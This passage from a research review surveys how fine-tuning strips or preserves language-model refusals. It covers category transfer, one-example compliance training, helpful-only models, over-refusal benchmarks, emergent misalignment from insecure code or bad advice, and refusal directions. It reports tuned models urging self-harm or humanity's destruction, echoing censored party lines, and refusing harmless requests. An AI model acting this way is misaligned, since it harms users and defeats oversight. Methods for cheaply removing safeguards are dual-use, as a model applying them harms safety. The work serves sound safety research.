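Removing cybersecurity refusals did not remove the rest, as it should have if all refusals depended on a single shared mechanism. Removing physical-safety refusals did affect other categories, which should not have happened if each category had a separate mechanism. The results fit better with a model that has both a general tendency to refuse and narrower habits tied to particular subjects. Training on physical safety would then weaken the general tendency, while training on cybersecurity would mostly teach the model that this one subject is acceptable.

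Another of Mushtaq and colleagues' tests supports this. They gave the models harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mistral originally refused 42% of them and Qwen 51.5%. These rates changed little after refusal unlearning on cybersecurity, to 44.5% for Mistral and 47% for Qwen. After refusal unlearning on physical safety, they fell to 34.5% and 10.5%. So the models that lost refusals across many subjects also refused fewer harmless requests. They also found that physical safety overlaps with the other categories inside Mistral more than cybersecurity does.

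The subject may not be the only reason for the asymmetry. The cybersecurity requests came from a single published collection, while the physical-safety requests came from several. Training on varied requests may generalize more broadly than training on similar ones, whatever the subject. GPT-3.5 also sorted the requests into categories. If it put some hacking requests under physical safety, the model trained on that category was trained directly on hacking, which would explain part of the apparent transfer.

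The Qwen comparison is also complicated by a difference in training method. Mushtaq and colleagues trained only a small add-on for cybersecurity, but retrained all of the model's weights for physical safety, because lighter training only led Qwen to write its refusals as snippets of computer code. Heavier training might well have more side effects. The difference in training can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral shows the same asymmetry with the small add-on in both cases, but it does make the Mistral rows better evidence.

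For the bias and toxicity columns, the judge decided whether a reply was biased or toxic, so these scores also don't measure refusals in the usual sense. A typical bias question describes an ambiguous situation involving people of two religions and asks which of them did something wrong. The right reply is that there is no way to tell. Mistral's fall from 96.5% to 39.5% therefore means that it began accusing people on the basis of their religion. This is arguably worse than a lost refusal, because the question can be answered without harming anyone, but it is a different kind of change. Similarly, a toxicity score of 99% after cybersecurity training shows that the replies weren't toxic, but not that the model would still refuse a request to write something hateful.

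#### Keeping the other refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the training with harmless examples and examples of refusals from the other categories mixed in. The added examples helped most when Mistral was fine-tuned on physical safety. Without them, it refused 17% of cybersecurity requests and scored 45% on bias. With them, it refused 99% and scored 96%, while still refusing only 28% of physical-safety requests. For Qwen after refusal unlearning, the added examples raised cybersecurity refusals from 13% to 55%, well short of the original 93%.

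So a model can learn to answer one category of request and still refuse another, although it tends to answer both when the training data gives it no reason to separate them. This is encouraging for a company that wants a specialised model, but the company can only include examples from categories it thinks of. Mistral also ended up refusing far more cybersecurity requests than the original model, which refused 67%. The extra examples seem to have taught it new refusals as well as preserving the old ones.

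### One mild request and 15 models

The physical-safety training used hundreds of requests, but Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that one can be enough. They trained 15 open models to comply with one request for a fake news article that could cause panic, and all 15 became more willing to comply with harmful requests in general. The request contains no mention of violence, crime or anything sexually explicit.

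Microsoft also broke down the result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by subject, and compliance rose in every category of SORRY-Bench. The other 14 models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, two of Google's Gemma models, three of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, four of Mistral's Ministral 3 models and four of Alibaba's Qwen models. They had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and several were trained to reason before answering.

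This is clear evidence of transfer. The single training example, a request for a fake news story, contained no information about fraud or weapons and couldn't have covered the dozens of other subjects. GPT-OSS-20B must have answered the other requests using what it had learned earlier, and the training changed only whether it would answer.

The result is much weaker evidence about removing refusals by accident. The training deliberately pushed the models towards compliance, so the result shows how little data somebody needs if they are trying to remove refusals and can train the model as they like. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records isn't doing anything similar. The request is also mild only compared with the rest of the list. A story meant to cause panic is still harmful, so the models were learning to do something there was good reason to refuse.

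Compliance rose in every category here, while Mistral's cybersecurity training left much untouched. This may be partly because the tests and training methods differed. SORRY-Bench measures compliance in every category, while Mushtaq and colleagues scored two of theirs for biased or toxic content. The nature of the request could also matter. A question about computer attacks can look like a technical exercise, so a model could learn to answer it without learning anything about requests with a bad purpose. The fake news request has an openly harmful purpose, so a model that learns to grant it may have learned that such a purpose is no reason to refuse, which would apply to almost every refused request. This is a guess. Testing it would require training copies of the same model in the same way, each on a single request, and varying how openly harmful the requests are.

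### Models trained to comply with everything

Developers sometimes want to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. A refusal doesn't reveal what the model can do, so they train a helpful-only model, a version that is supposed to comply with every request, and test that instead.

In 2026, Khursheed, Sosis, Roger and colleagues studied how well helpful-only models work. They examined five existing ones. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two were based on Alibaba's Qwen: Jinx-32B and a version of Qwen3.5-35B with its refusals removed by editing the weights directly. They also made their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, using maths problems and examples of compliance with harmful requests. The Claude models are much closer to the frontier than the 7-billion-parameter models used in the category experiments.

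#### Transfer to another language and to politics

The effect of fine-tuning carried over from English to Chinese. Khursheed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models only on English examples, but the models also complied with most of the requests in StrongREJECT when these were translated into Chinese.

Qwen models avoid questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The simplest version of the training had them practise answering requests about crime and contained nothing about these subjects, yet afterwards they also refused fewer of these questions, in both Chinese and English. The most obvious explanation is that they learned something general about refusing.

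But fewer refusals didn't always mean franker answers. Khursheed and colleagues counted a reply as censored if the model either refused or gave the party's line. When the models reasoned before answering, the original Qwen3.5-35B censored 93.5% of its replies, refusing in 21% and giving the party line in 72.5%. The edited version refused none of the requests but gave the party line in 96.5% of its replies.

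Jinx-32B did somewhat better, with 50% of its replies giving the party line and 5% refusing. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 gave no censored replies on the same measure, so the questions can be answered. Training evidently taught the Qwen models at least two separate things, to decline these questions and to give approved answers to them, and removing the refusals doesn't remove the approved answers. Judged only by its compliance rate, the edited model would have looked like a complete success.

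#### Leftover refusals and regret

Two of the Claude models still refused some harmful requests in StrongREJECT and other tests. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 did so often, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. Anthropic hasn't published how it trained them, so it's hard to say why. But these results show that a developer with full access to a large commercial model's weights can try to remove its refusals and fail to remove them all.

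Other models gave harmful answers but, if the user asked about them, said that they shouldn't have. Jinx-32B and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 did this often, and the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained with the simple method did it very often. These models could evidently still classify the request as harmful. Training had left that ability largely intact but changed whether they acted on the classification when the request came in.

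The regret seems to show that both the original refusals and the new compliance were superficial. Training removed the refusals without changing the model's views about harm, and a follow-up question was enough to get the model to express those views again. Whether a model refuses is apparently easy to change in either direction, while its opinions about what is harmful are harder to change. Some of the helpful-only models did change more broadly in character, including some emergent misalignment (broadly malicious behaviour that narrow training can produce), so refusal isn't fully separate from the rest of a model's character.

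Most of the existing helpful-only models also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt explicitly told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model that had only learned to follow instructions would have refused. When Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on a written description of a consistent helpful-only character, the models expressed regret less often and were better at refusing when told to, while still complying with harmful requests otherwise.

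#### What happened with harmless data

As a control, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of harmless data and repeated the training. The models' harmful compliance stayed low, so the refusals had disappeared because the models were trained to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, not because of further training alone. This agrees with the studies in which Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed after training on maths and science, but is harder to reconcile with the large drop in refusals that Qi and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

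In another experiment, they trained base models only on harmless maths conversations. The models also learned to follow instructions on other subjects, which is a form of transfer. But some often refused harmful requests, even though none of the examples contained a refusal. One likely reason is that recent pretraining text includes many chatbot conversations, from which a model can learn what assistants refuse before it is trained to act as one. If so, refusals don't come only from safety training, and harmless fine-tuning can sometimes bring them out.

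### Harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses

Apart from the controls, the training data in these experiments was at least somewhat harmful. Refusals may therefore have weakened either because the model was trained to do harmful things or because it was trained to answer requests it used to refuse. Training a model to answer harmless requests that it normally refuses can separate the two explanations.

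Models fairly often refuse harmless requests. A cautious model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill". *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on about 1,100 requests that sound dangerous but that human reviewers considered safe to answer in the right context. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of them, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. The test includes only requests that at least one model refused, so these results greatly exaggerate how often models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. The obvious remedy for a company whose customers keep running into such refusals is to fine-tune the model on good answers.

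#### A learned change from refusing to complying

This remedy can also weaken refusals of dangerous requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Safety Offset Learning* and proposed a general explanation, based on comparing what the model would have done with each training example to what the example teaches it to do. If the model would have refused a request that the example answers, the example teaches it to comply instead of refusing, whether the request is harmful or only looks harmful to the model.

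The risk depends on how widely the model generalizes from this training. It could learn to answer one kind of harmless request and still refuse everything else, or it could learn to refuse less in general and answer dangerous requests too.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on nine sets of harmless requests with harmless answers. For each set, they measured how often the model refused the requests before training. After training, they gave it 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a published list, and counted the replies without a refusal phrase.

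| Initial refusal of the training requests | Could a surface cue explain the change? | Harmful compliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 0.91 | No | 0.69 |
| 0.33 | No | 0.11 |

Across all nine datasets, the model's initial refusal rate alone barely predicted how much harmful compliance would follow training, with a rank correlation of 0.10 (1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no match). The model had refused two of the datasets almost equally often, but training on one led to about 26 harmful replies and training on the other led to about 359. Compliance transferred only when training changed the model's behaviour a lot and no surface cue could account for the change.

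Wang and colleagues trained only once per dataset, so small differences between the nine datasets mean little. The gap between 0.05 and 0.69 is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about seven times the largest difference that Fraser and colleagues attributed to chance in their own experiments. The crude search for refusal phrases is a bigger concern than the single training runs.

For their main comparison, they also had a language model score each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives average scores on AdvBench after three kinds of fine-tuning. The ordinary data is a cleaned version of Alpaca.

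| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data chosen to teach the change | Explicitly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

All three models became substantially more harmful after training on data that contained no harmful answers, though far less harmful than after training on explicitly harmful data. Llama Guard flagged none of the harmless examples, so a company using it to screen customers' training data would have let them through.

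Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on four matched datasets of 100 examples that differed in how often the model refused the requests before training. The model's harmfulness score was 1.01 before training. It rose to 1.07 with the dataset whose requests were refused 6% of the time, 1.62 at 18%, 1.72 at 49% and 2.03 at 88%. These results again come from one run per dataset, but the score rose with each increase in the refusal rate, as the explanation predicts.

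#### How much the explanation covers

The idea of a learned change accounts for several seemingly unrelated results. Training Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers did relatively little damage in Fraser and colleagues' tests. Such training requires almost no change in behaviour, so there is little to transfer. Ordinary instruction data contains few requests that a model refuses, which would explain why it barely affected the three models that Wang and colleagues tested. Training on a single fake news request can have more effect than training on thousands of maths problems if the model initially refuses that request.

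This explanation can't account for everything. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, random noise removed refusals without any training examples. Alpaca also clearly weakened refusals in the older models that Qi and colleagues tested, though perhaps those models refused many more of the Alpaca requests to begin with. It seems at least as likely that refusals can disappear in two ways. A model can learn to answer where it used to refuse, and training can also disrupt the refusals, as noise does. Gentler training settings address disruption, but they don't obviously help when the data teaches the model to stop refusing.

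Training on wrongly refused requests isn't always harmful, either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on such requests from the FalseReject training set, which has about 15,000, and reported far fewer unnecessary refusals with no loss of overall safety. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because the answers in the two datasets are different. The FalseReject answers describe a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, help fully with the safe one, and explain the concern about the other, so the model practises telling the two apart as it learns to answer. Wang and colleagues' data has plain answers, which don't encourage the model to keep checking for unsafe readings.

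This fits the finding that Mistral kept its other refusals when Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of them. In both cases, the training that preserved refusals covered where to stop as well as what to answer. The connection is still an inference from separate studies with different models and tests. A much better test would train two copies of one model on the same wrongly refused requests, one with plain answers and the other with answers like FalseReject's.

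A company that sells fine-tuning could check for the problem by running a customer's requests through the original model and counting how many it refuses. A high count would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome. In Wang and colleagues' results, refusal rates of 0.94 and 0.91 led to completely different outcomes, and the researchers have no general way to tell in advance whether a dataset contains a surface cue that would limit the damage. The company would still have to test the fine-tuned model on harmful requests, including requests on subjects the customer's data never mentions.

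## What does training on profanity, rudeness or bad advice change?

Training a model to swear makes it coarser, and training it on bad advice can make it openly malicious. There is much less evidence that either kind of training gets it to reveal technical information it used to withhold, partly because most of the experiments didn't test for this.

Refusal tests use harmful requests. To study a model's character, researchers instead ask ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and look for hostile or dangerous answers. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, it may swear at users but still refuse to help with a weapon, or be polite and help with anything.

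Fine-tuning can also change a model's manner by accident. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found in *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity* that a little fine-tuning on harmless data can significantly change how readily Gemma, Llama and Phi models write toxic text. They also found it hard to predict how toxic versions tuned and shared by the public would be.

### A model that learned to swear

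The most direct test of swearing comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Its author had Llama-3.1-8B write short encyclopedia-style answers on random Wikipedia topics, then had another AI system rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models screened the rewrites for anything objectionable besides the language, and about 2,000 passed. The author then trained one copy of Llama on the profane answers and another on the plain ones.

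Both copies answered open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for and what they would say to a bored user. The profane copy swore, was less coherent, and gave many selfish or provocative answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it said it would bring in a global minimum wage and ban most fossil fuels.

The automated judge made this look worse than it was, partly because it marked answers down for swearing. It gave 10 out of 100 for alignment with human values to an enthusiastic, very sweary description of the Svalbard seed vault, written in reply to the bored user. The author switched to another judge and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced this bias but didn't remove it. The author then read the 75 lowest-rated answers and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were selfish. The copy trained on plain answers gave no malicious ones. Since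 these 75 were the worst of a larger set, the overall share of malicious answers was presumably well below 13%.

The same author had also trained Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, which is known to make models malicious. Models trained on it tend to sound like cartoon villains, while the profane model's worst answers sounded more like an unpleasant person. Nearly everything the profane model wrote fitted the character of somebody who swears a lot.

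This is a small study of one model, and one person did most of the labelling (relatives checked 10 of the labels). The control also has a weakness, because Llama wrote the plain answers itself but another system rewrote the profane ones. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers does relatively little damage, so some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar writing rather than the swearing. A better control would have had the same system rewrite the answers politely.

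The experiment's main limitation as evidence about refused knowledge is that the author never sent either copy a list of harmful requests, so the profane model may have refused them as reliably as before.

No published study appears to have trained a model on slurs and then measured whether it gives out dangerous technical information. Training on slurs could plausibly weaken other refusals more than training on ordinary swearing, because models often refuse to write slurs. The training would teach a model to comply where it used to refuse, and the experiments of Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that this kind of change can spread to other requests. But a model could also learn that slurs are acceptable and still refuse everything else it refused before.

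#### Harmless answers about excrement

Bostock (2025) ran a similar test in an afternoon and posted it as *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* The training data was 200 harmless, correct answers with a scatological theme. One question asks what a person might find on a pavement, and the answer is dog poo. After this training, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered eight ordinary questions 200 times each. In rare cases, it expressed a wish to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

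Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, commented that fine-tuning on harmless data alone can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1–2% of the time. He suggested a control that paired the same questions with ordinary answers. Bostock ran one, and it produced fewer harmful replies.

That supports the effect, but the scatological training had to change the model much more than the ordinary training did. The average training loss (the −log p of the wanted answers) started at about 6 for the scatological answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and fell to about 1 for both. This means the probability the model gave a typical word fragment rose from about 0.25% to about 37% in the scatological answers, and from about 5% to about 37% in the ordinary ones. Another commenter then rewrote the answers in mystical language, which started at an even higher loss of about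 7, and got less misalignment. So unfamiliar answers alone probably don't explain the result.

### Emergent misalignment

Both forum experiments followed up a February 2025 study by Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The requests were for ordinary working code, and nothing in the data mentioned security. When asked about other subjects, the tuned model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make money, or argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

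In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for an educational purpose, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the study. So neither programming data nor insecure code is enough by itself, and the context matters too. The same security hole that helps a teacher who asked for it is careless or hostile when given to someone who wants working code.

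One natural reading is that the model infers what sort of assistant would write such an answer, and becomes more like it. In the *Peer Review File* for the study, a sceptical referee for *Nature* suggested that the educational requests might simply be a strong harmless cue that overrides whatever else the model would have learned. The referee also noted that, on one set of questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3% of the time. Betley, Warncke and colleagues replied that the effect was much stronger in the newer GPT-4.1, and cited a later study that found a rate of 48% for that model after training on insecure code.

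### Malice and compliance can come apart

The referee's main objection was that the result wasn't surprising. If a narrow dataset can make a model unlearn refusal in general, then training on insecure code may just have undone the safety training.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues used a previously published method to train other models to comply with harmful requests. These models helped users who asked for something harmful but, unlike the models trained on insecure code, didn't give malicious answers to innocent requests. The researchers distinguish misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, from misalignment, where the model behaves harmfully without being asked to.

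If training on bad advice worked by removing refusals, the tuned model should comply with many more harmful requests, such as those in StrongREJECT. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on ordinary questions. They saw no strong change on StrongREJECT and concluded that the model's handling of harmful requests was largely unaffected.

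The best evidence that training on bad advice does more than remove refusals comes from a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that before this training, the model gave misaligned answers to 7% of ordinary questions, mostly in a few narrow areas, and wasn't broadly malicious. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly malicious as the normal GPT-4o did. Losing refusals can't explain this change, because the model answered harmful requests both before and after.

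#### How far the separation goes

Bad-advice training may still weaken some refusals. The largest comparison so far is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), who trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets of bad examples, including insecure code, wrong financial advice and wrong maths. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions, leaving out any on the subject it was trained on. The eight kinds include "dangerous content", which covers harmful requests such as those for malware, and "CBRN risk", which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

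For each behaviour, they compared the rate of bad answers before training (*r*) with the rate afterwards (*r*′):

shift = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every answer is now bad. If a model went from 20% to 28% bad answers, the shift would be 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.1. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Dangerous content | CBRN risk | Refusal rate (points) |
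|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.176 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.080 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.036 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.035 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.053 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.000 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring whether training on bad advice about one subject unlocks dangerous technical help on another. CBRN risk changed less than almost anything else measured, and refusal rates changed by a few points. Two of the Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often, even though they gave more bad answers overall.

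The results for Ministral and Llama are less reassuring. Both produced far more dangerous content, and about a sixth of Ministral's previously acceptable CBRN answers became harmful. The small average change in refusals may hide this, because the average seems to cover all eight kinds of question, including factual ones that a model rarely has reason to refuse. Ministral's scores on general abilities also fell by nearly 7 points, and its share of coherent replies fell by 23 points. The judges rated whether an answer was harmful, so even a harmful CBRN answer may contain no usable information.

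For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and these models showed almost no shift. The damage therefore came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning on those subjects. The controls are also some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does little harm, at least with well-written answers and these training settings.

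### The characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied the internals of GPT-4o to find out why bad advice about one subject would make a model malicious in general. They first showed that insecure code isn't the only training data that has this effect. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, each with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers about any subject made the model malicious, while training on correct ones didn't. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

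The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate patterns called features. Each feature tends to become active with a particular kind of text. They had about 2.1 million to search through, so they worked in steps:

1. They gave the original and tuned models the same ordinary questions and recorded how active each feature was.
2. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
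3. They added each of these artificially to the original model, to see whether it would start giving malicious answers.
4. They subtracted the most promising ones from the malicious models, to see whether the malice went away.

In ordinary text, one feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made that model malicious, and subtracting it from the tuned models made them much less malicious. The rise in its activity also separated every malicious model they tested from every normal one.

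The change may spread because a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including bad ones. Training on bad advice reinforces anything that makes bad advice more likely, including the imitation of a villainous character. That character also has views about money, marriage and the future of humanity, so the model becomes more likely to express those too.

The model also seems to partly lose its usual character as it takes on a new one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features whose activity fell most. Many of them relate to explaining things and giving sensible advice. Restoring just one of these, which is active at the start of every assistant reply, brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the malicious models tested.

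A model can change in these ways without gaining or losing information. Betley, Warncke and colleagues report that their insecure-code models kept their knowledge and abilities, and used them to give harmful answers. The profanity result is consistent with this, with the model taking on a crude character rather than a villainous one, though nobody has checked which features changed in the profanity-trained model.

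#### How much bad data it takes

A company is unlikely to train a model entirely on bad advice, but some mistakes may get into its data. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were incorrect. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% were incorrect, before the model's answers to ordinary questions showed any misalignment. It might therefore serve as an early warning.

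Training on mistakes that people make naturally may be less dangerous than training on mistakes that a model writes on purpose. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human data, including poor maths answers and vulnerable code, some versions became incoherent and misaligned. Among the versions that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Harmless human data raised the helpful-only model's misalignment score to as much as three times its original level, but almost entirely in areas where that model already behaved badly.

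### How robust is the effect?

In July 2026, Rao and colleagues argued that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Training on good advice removed most of the misalignment within about 40 examples, and the second round of bad advice didn't bring it back.

Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model malicious again, so the apparent lasting protection had come from the difference in length. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and sudden changes in the weights, although an earlier study had reported one.

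This challenge is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Rao and colleagues reproduced the basic effect. Their evidence comes from one model and mostly one subject, with eight test questions. It counts most against claims that a little good data repairs a model permanently. OpenAI had reported that 120 examples of secure code brought a malicious GPT-4o almost back to normal. That recovery was quick, but nobody has shown that it would survive more bad data, or that it doesn't depend on the length of the answers.

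In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a reader objected to the word "broad" because the misbehaviour mostly spreads across topics within requests for open-ended advice, which is a fairly narrow range. The reply was that this depends on the definition of "broad".

Domingues and colleagues published four months after Rao and colleagues, and their work bears on both complaints, though it wasn't a reply. They used a much larger set of questions and found changes in deception, discrimination and other behaviours well outside advice-giving. Their controls paired the same requests with good answers, which makes it hard to attribute these changes to the subject matter. But they did find that the traditional eight questions can be misleading. Averaged over their eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions but a shift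 of 0.18 in discrimination. Two models with the same score on the eight questions often misbehaved in very different ways.

Susceptibility varied enormously between models, though each was trained only once per dataset. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, barely changed. This is weak evidence that newer models are immune, because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method left a large part of it untouched. Size also predicted little, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the second most affected.

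Emergent misalignment occurs, but its strength depends heavily on the model, the data and the questions. A percentage from one study is therefore weak evidence of how another model would behave.

### Harmless data can change a model's politics, or its century

The effects of training can also spread to unrelated subjects without making a model malicious or unlocking anything. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of 19th-century bird names that are no longer used. The model began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. It said the US had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli dishes made its political answers more pro-Israel.

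The model had never refused to discuss telegraphs, so no refusal was lost. What changed was the character it adopted. The researchers explain this with an informal version of Bayes' theorem. Suppose that training could produce either a broad 19th-century character (*B*) or a narrow one that appears only when somebody asks about birds (*N*). Given the training data *D*, the odds between them are:

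P(*B* | *D*) / P(*N* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *B*) / P(*D* | *N*)] × [P(*B*) / P(*N*)]

Both characters would use the old bird names, so both explain the data equally well and the first ratio on the right is about 1. The outcome then depends on which character was more plausible before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on a great deal of text by people from the 19th century and none by people who write as if they lived then only when naming birds, so it takes on the broad character. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is after the fact, and it doesn't let anyone predict what a new dataset will do.

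Political opinions can shift in the same way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with defensible answers that leaned either right or left. All the data passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The model trained on right-leaning answers also moved right on criminal justice and the environment, and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved left. The training also affected choices between physical directions. The original model chose options such as "right" and "clockwise" 47% of the time, compared with about 54% after right-leaning training and about 41% after left-leaning training.

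Some answers were much nastier than the training data. One right-leaning version made pseudoscientific claims about race and intelligence, and a left-leaning one spoke favourably of political violence. Both were responses to leading questions, and the average shift was smaller. Scores on an outside test of political opinion moved only slightly, and Gemma-3-12B, a smaller open model, shifted less than GPT-4.1.

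Another of their experiments is closer to the profanity study, because it kept the facts and changed the tone. The researchers wrote accurate answers to 100 food-safety questions in a plain style, then rewrote them in the voice of a glossy wellness magazine. On unrelated health questions, a judge scored each model from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.10, the version trained on plain answers 0.05, and the version trained on the wellness style 0.58. The wellness version was also worse at challenging dangerous delusions. When a user blamed a phone mast for intrusive thoughts, it sympathised and accepted the premise, whereas the original model corrected the mistake.

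A change of tone can therefore do harm without revealing any secret information, and a test of refusals would probably miss it. The direction of the change can also be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model more liberal or conservative by training it to support particular teams. The model's political answers changed, and a few became radical, but they showed no clear liberal or conservative lean.

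## Why can refusals be lost together?

A change in a model's character can affect its answers on every subject. But a model can also stop refusing across dozens of subjects while its character stays much the same, so something other than character must connect those refusals.

Researchers have proposed five main explanations. Several could be right at once because they concern different things, from the model's internal activity to how its weights change during training.

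| Explanation | How harmless training would weaken refusals | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | It disturbs an internal signal that all refusals use | Refusals on different subjects weaken together |
| First words | It changes how replies begin | Keeping the openings steady protects refusals |
| Conflicting examples | Some harmless examples push the weights against safety | Leaving those examples out protects refusals |
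| Curvature | The path of training bends towards changes that damage refusals | Damage starts slowly, then speeds up |
| Routing | The last layers stop turning recognition of harm into refusal | The model still recognises harm, and refusals are easy to restore |

### A signal that many refusals share

At each point in its processing, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. The further the state lies along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

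In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction in the activations that goes with refusing. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they strengthened it. For example, strengthening it made one version of Gemma decline to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

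If refusals about weapons, fraud and hate speech all depend on one signal, any training that weakens the signal will weaken them all, and should do so by similar amounts. Refusals weakened unevenly after Mushtaq and colleagues' cybersecurity training, but they could still share a signal. Training might also change which requests trigger the signal, which could weaken refusals on some topics more than others.

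Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concern crime or hate speech, while others are unrelated to safety, such as declining a question too vague to answer.

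Each kind of refusal had its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. It made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The main difference was in how the refusals were worded. For instance, the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

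Joad and colleagues also found a component common to all 11 kinds. In each model, between 70% and 87% of the refusals they tested depended on it. In Gemma, no direction for a single kind of refusal accounted for more than about 14%. The researchers describe a shared core with a long tail of features for particular subjects and styles. This resembles the combination of a general tendency and narrower habits that would explain Mushtaq and colleagues' uneven results, although the two studies used different models and categories.

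#### Recognising harm is a separate signal

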